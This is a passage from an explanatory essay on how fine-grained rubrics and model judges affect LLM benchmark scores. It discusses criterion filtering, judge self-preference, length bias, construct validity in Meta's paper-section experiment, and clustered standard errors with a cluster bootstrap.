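The intended order is also an imperfect standard, because the better answers were usually longer, and about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them was associated with length. Still, the lawyers' rubric scores barely reflected differences they found when comparing answers directly, so a kappa of 0.743 with the rubric verdicts doesn't establish that the judges recognize good legal work.

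### Why dropping and rewriting may differ

If an editor rewrites a criterion and picks the wrong reading of it, every judge may apply that reading. Dropping the criterion avoids this risk because the other criteria keep their meaning.

The two studies also measured success differently. *CalibratedRubric* calculates agreement only on the criteria it keeps. If judges and people disagree most about politeness, removing that criterion raises their average agreement even though the judges haven't improved. Han and Kim's judges still had to score all of a quality such as coherence, including its disputed parts. The materials differed too, with one result coming from legal tasks and the other from news summaries.

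Removing a criterion also means that the score no longer reflects that quality, and agreement on the remaining criteria can't show this loss. A fair comparison of the methods would require applying both to the same rubric and checking the final scores against people's overall opinions of the responses, which neither study did.

Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find ambiguous clauses, then settling their meaning with a small set of human labels or the original instructions to raters. The landlord rubric's author could show a few people the emails on which the judges disagreed about politeness, then rewrite the criterion to match the people's answers.

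## What finer rubrics do to comparisons between models

A ranking of models is wrong only when scoring errors lower some models' scores more than others'. Finer rubrics might reduce such errors or make it easier to distinguish models of similar quality. They should at least show which criteria account for a gap in scores.

### Rankings from different judges

Coarse scoring can rank models well. WildBench, which Lin and colleagues released in 2024, tests models on difficult requests from real chats. Its judge reads a checklist for each request but gives a single score from 1 to 10. Among the leading models of the time, these scores correlated at 0.95 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

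Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared WildBench's method with yes/no verdicts on Prosa, their benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats. Three judges from different companies (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4) scored 16 models. The researchers also repeated the analysis without the criteria that didn't help rank the models or that produced unstable verdicts.

| | Single score | Yes/no criteria | Yes/no criteria, filtered |
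|---|---|---|---|
| Models given the same rank by the two judges that differed most | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Average Spearman correlation between judges' rankings | 0.986 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average gap between neighboring models | 2.24 points | 2.22 points | 3.26 points |
| Gap between first and last | 33.5 points | 33.3 points | 48.9 points |

Yes/no verdicts made the judges' rankings more alike, but the rankings were already similar. In a ranking of 16 models, about five swaps between neighbors would produce a correlation of 0.986. With single scores, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two judges ranked GPT-5.2 first. With filtered yes/no criteria, all three ranked GPT-5.2 first.

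The yes/no criteria seem to have removed one judge's bias toward a model from its own company. However, GPT-5.2 also wrote the criteria, after reading three sample answers that included one of its own. These criteria may therefore favor GPT-5.2, and every judge that applied them would repeat the bias. Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgments to future work, so the judges' perfect agreement doesn't show that the ranking is correct. Having a different model write the criteria would show whether GPT-5.2 keeps its lead.

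The filter also used the same models and judges that the researchers then used to measure agreement, so the unfiltered result, 14 of 16, is better evidence for yes/no verdicts. Filtering also drops criteria that all 16 models failed, so if a stronger model later met some of them, it would get no credit.

### Wider gaps between models

Filtering increased the average gap between neighboring models by 47%, which Malaquias Junior and colleagues describe as an improvement in Prosa's ability to distinguish between models. The average gap is the distance from the first model to the last divided by 15, so the last two rows of the table contain the same finding. Without the filter, yes/no verdicts didn't widen the gaps.

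Most of the increase in the gap between models probably comes from dividing by fewer criteria. Suppose one model meets 80 of 100 criteria and another meets 75, and 30 of the criteria are so easy that both models meet them. Dropping those 30 leaves scores of 50/70 and 45/70. The gap grows from 5 to 7.1 percentage points, although the models still differ on the same criteria.

Prosa's filter reduced 12,920 criteria to 8,408. If the best and worst models had met equal numbers of the dropped criteria, dividing by the smaller total would have widened the gap between their scores by 54%, to about 51 points. The gap grew to 48.9 points, so the smaller total is more than enough to explain the increase.

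A wider gap makes it easier to tell two models apart only if the uncertainty grows by a smaller factor than the gap. In the example with 100 criteria, both grow by about the same factor, so the models are no easier to tell apart. Dropping criteria with unstable verdicts should help, because it removes noise. Malaquias Junior and colleagues don't report standard errors, so we can't tell how much it helped on Prosa.

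### Which criteria produce a gap

When a score is a sum of points, the gap between two groups is the sum of their gaps on the individual criteria:

gap = Σ (mⱼ − sⱼ)

Here mⱼ and sⱼ are the two groups' average points on criterion j. Park and Han (2026) used this in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* to explain why essays by language models scored higher than essays by Korean school students. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 24 model essays and six student essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The model essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44.

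| Criterion | Contribution to the models' lead |
|---|---|
| Spelling norms | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | +2.06 |
| Seven other criteria on which models led | about +8.5 |
| Avoiding repeated words | −0.06 |
| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |
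| Total | +18.35 |

Spelling and register accounted for 44.7% of the models' net lead over students, after subtracting the points by which students led on other criteria. They accounted for about 35% of the models' lead before that subtraction. Without them, the models would still have been about 10 points ahead.

The weights don't explain the lead either, though changing the weights did reverse the ranking of the two landlord emails. The rubric gives half its points to expression, while the official Korean framework it draws on gives expression 10 points out of 45. If expression had the official share and the other two categories kept their relative weights, the averages that Park and Han report would still give a gap of about 19 points.

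The models' essays received the maximum score for spelling in every rating and for register in 70 of 72. These criteria could therefore hardly distinguish one model from another, although they did separate the models from the students.

The readers agreed least about some of the qualities on which students led. The intraclass correlation for the three readers' average was 0.82 for the total score, but only 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. A breakdown by criterion can therefore be unreliable even when the total score is consistent.

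The readers' beliefs about who wrote each essay may also have affected the scores. They had helped write the rubric after seeing earlier essays labeled by source, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. A reader who thought a student had written an essay might have found it more creative for that reason. The sample also had only two student essays from each of three school levels, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old. So the breakdown explains the gap in these 30 essays but is weak evidence about students and current models in general.

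### Longer responses and higher scores

A long report has more chances to meet a criterion than a short one. On ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues found that report length correlated with score at about 0.24 to 0.28 for the research agents from Google and OpenAI. The correlation was lower for Perplexity's agent, which wrote the shortest reports. With 101 reports per agent, a correlation of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.43 and would account for about 7% of the variation in scores.

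Longer reports may score higher because they contain more of the required information. Alternatively, a judge may see a long passage on the right subject and pass the criterion without checking for the required point. Sharma and colleagues think much of the correlation between length and score reflects real information, because each criterion requires particular content. But they acknowledge that length could also bias a judge's verdicts on individual criteria.

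The correlation can't separate coverage from padding because both explanations predict that longer reports will meet more criteria. Length and score could also rise together without either affecting the other, if prompts on some subjects call for longer reports and have easier criteria.

As Sharma and colleagues note, separating the explanations would take an experiment that varies length while holding the information constant. An evaluator could prepare four versions of each report:

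| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Half the required information | A | B |
| All the required information | C | D |

If scores depend only on information, two answers with the same information will get the same score even if one is padded. If padding helps, the padded answer will score higher. FLASK's padding test made part of this comparison by lengthening answers without adding content.

Rubrics could favor long responses even when the judge ignores padding. When most criteria reward content, a response that includes every possibly relevant fact will meet some of them by luck, and it loses no points for irrelevant facts unless another criterion penalizes them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports a similar effect when models wrote missing sections of research papers. Without a length limit, the models' sections were up to two or three times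 as long as the originals, which tended to raise their rubric scores.

### When a rubric favors the wrong text

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues gave each model a published computer science paper without its abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion. They told the model to write the missing section and stay within about 15% of the original's length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 were both the writers and the judges. When a judge simply picked the better section, it chose the model-written version over the published one 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on the writer and the judge. When it used a standard rubric that a language model had generated for the section, the model-written version scored higher every time.

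The rubrics were mostly long lists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A conclusion that mentions every experiment meets more of these criteria than one that picks out the main finding, even if the second is better written. The criteria therefore penalized human authors for deliberately leaving out details that belonged elsewhere in the paper. If that diagnosis is right, rewarding coverage can be a mistake, and the longer reports on ResearchRubrics might not be better even if their higher scores came entirely from extra information.

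The rubrics for paper sections had many separate criteria but largely measured how much of the paper a section covered, not whether it served its own purpose well. This is a problem of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from major AI conferences and found that 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. It recommends measuring the parts of a complex ability separately, which finer rubrics make easier, and controlling for other abilities that affect the score.

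However, the evidence that the judges were wrong depends on Li and colleagues' assumption that the published sections were better because they came from high-quality papers. The only human judgments they report are 38 blind comparisons, 18 of paper sections and 20 of stories, which they made themselves. In each, they compared a model trained with Meta's method to the same model before training, and they preferred the trained model 35 times. They never compared a published section with a model's version, so these comparisons don't test whether the judges preferred worse writing.

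To correct the judges, the researchers had a language model repeatedly revise the instructions for generating rubrics so that the published sections would score higher than the models' versions. On five papers not used in this process, the published sections went from 4.2 points behind to as much as 2.76 points ahead. The researchers told the model making the revisions to look for real differences in quality, not superficial signs of human writing. But the process was designed to put the human sections first, so its success isn't independent evidence that they are better.

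A later, more informative check grouped papers by their rated writing quality. Under the revised rubrics, the published sections outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poorly written ones. It is not obvious why a rubric that only detected human authorship would produce this pattern.

Li and colleagues generated three sets of rubrics in this way, and the models' ranking depended heavily on the set used. GPT-5.6 was the judge each time, and a score of 10 means a model did as well as the human authors.

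| Model | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 8.5 |

Muse Spark, a Meta model, ranked ninth of ten models on the first set of criteria and second on the next, with the same judge. The sets differ partly by design, because the researchers optimized the later ones to expose faults that remained in a model they had trained on the earlier ones. On Prosa, by contrast, the ranking hardly changed when different judges applied the same criteria. An evaluator who tries several judges but only one set of criteria could easily overestimate how stable a ranking is.

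Training on a rubric can also distort a comparison. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on the first set, its score on that set rose from 8.1 to 11.0, but its score on the second fell from 10.4 to 7.0, so they ranked each model by its lowest score on the three sets. This makes it harder for a model to reach the top by satisfying only one set, though a model could still benefit from training on two of the three, as the final version of Qwen did.

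### How large a gap has to be

Even with sound criteria, a small gap between two models' scores may come from the choice of prompts. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers in their review date from 2018 to 2024, and most of the benchmarks didn't use rubrics with model judges, so the share may differ for current rubric benchmarks.

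Fine rubrics make it easy to underestimate the uncertainty because they produce so many verdicts. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts with 25 criteria each, and a model meets 65% of the criteria. If the 2,500 verdicts were independent, the standard error of the score would be:

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 2,500) = 0.0095, or 0.95 points

But the verdicts come in groups of 25 that all concern the same response. If the model misunderstands a prompt, it may fail most of that prompt's criteria at once. To allow for this, we multiply the standard error by:

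√(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of criteria per prompt and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is √5.8, or 2.4, and the standard error becomes 2.3 points. The 2,500 verdicts contain about as much information as 431 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval widens from about 63–67% to about 60–70%.

Statisticians call the larger figure a clustered standard error. Its size depends on the correlation, which varies between benchmarks. With the average correlation of 0.098 that Zhu found for science checklists, the standard error would be 1.7 points.

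The next table shows how the standard error changes with the size of the benchmark, again with 65% of criteria met and a correlation of 0.2.

| Prompts | Criteria per prompt | If verdicts were independent | Allowing for shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.13 points | 2.86 points |
| 100 | 25 | 0.95 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.67 | 2.22 |
| 200 | 25 | 0.67 | 1.62 |

The last two rows have the same number of verdicts, but doubling the prompts reduces the error far more than doubling the criteria. With 100 prompts, the error can't fall below 2.13 points however many criteria each prompt has. Finer rubrics therefore do little to distinguish models with similar scores once each prompt has a few dozen criteria. The benefit may be even smaller than in the table, because splitting one criterion into several similar ones would probably raise the correlation.

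The illustration with 25 criteria per prompt is close to the size of ResearchRubrics. With partial credit, Sharma and colleagues report average scores of 67.7% for Google's agent, 66.4% for OpenAI's and 56.6% for Perplexity's. If each score had a standard error of 2.3 points, the standard error of the difference between two agents would be:

2.3 × √(2(1 − r))

Here r is the correlation between the two agents' scores across prompts. It is probably positive, because a hard prompt is likely to lower both scores. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also 2.3 points. In that case, the 1.3-point gap between the top two agents could easily be due to chance, but both are clearly ahead of Perplexity's agent. For that gap to be statistically significant, r would have to be at least about 0.96.

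Agreement between judges doesn't remove this uncertainty. On Prosa, all three judges ranked GPT-4o above GPT-4o Mini, although one judge's scores put them only 0.5 points apart. The judges read the same responses to the same prompts, so their agreement can't show whether the order would hold with other prompts. If the correlation between verdicts were 0.2, each of these scores would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, even with 981 prompts.

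### Resampling by prompt

Evaluators don't need to assume a correlation if they have the verdicts. They can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new sets of prompts from the benchmark, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, keep all the verdicts on both models' responses. A prompt drawn twice counts twice.
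3. Calculate both models' scores and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate confidence interval.

If the interval includes zero, the benchmark hasn't clearly separated the models. Keeping each prompt's verdicts together preserves the correlation between them. Drawing verdicts individually would ignore that correlation and reproduce the misleading error of 0.95 points. Keeping both models' responses to a prompt together also accounts for prompts that are hard for both models.

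When every prompt counts equally, the standard error of the average difference between the two models is the standard deviation of their per-prompt score differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If the differences have a standard deviation of 23 points over 100 prompts, the standard error is 2.3 points.

Resampling measures only the uncertainty from having a limited set of prompts. It can't detect a rubric that favors the wrong responses. In Meta's experiment, the model's section scored above the published one in every comparison under the standard rubric, so every resample would have given the model's section the same 100% win rate.
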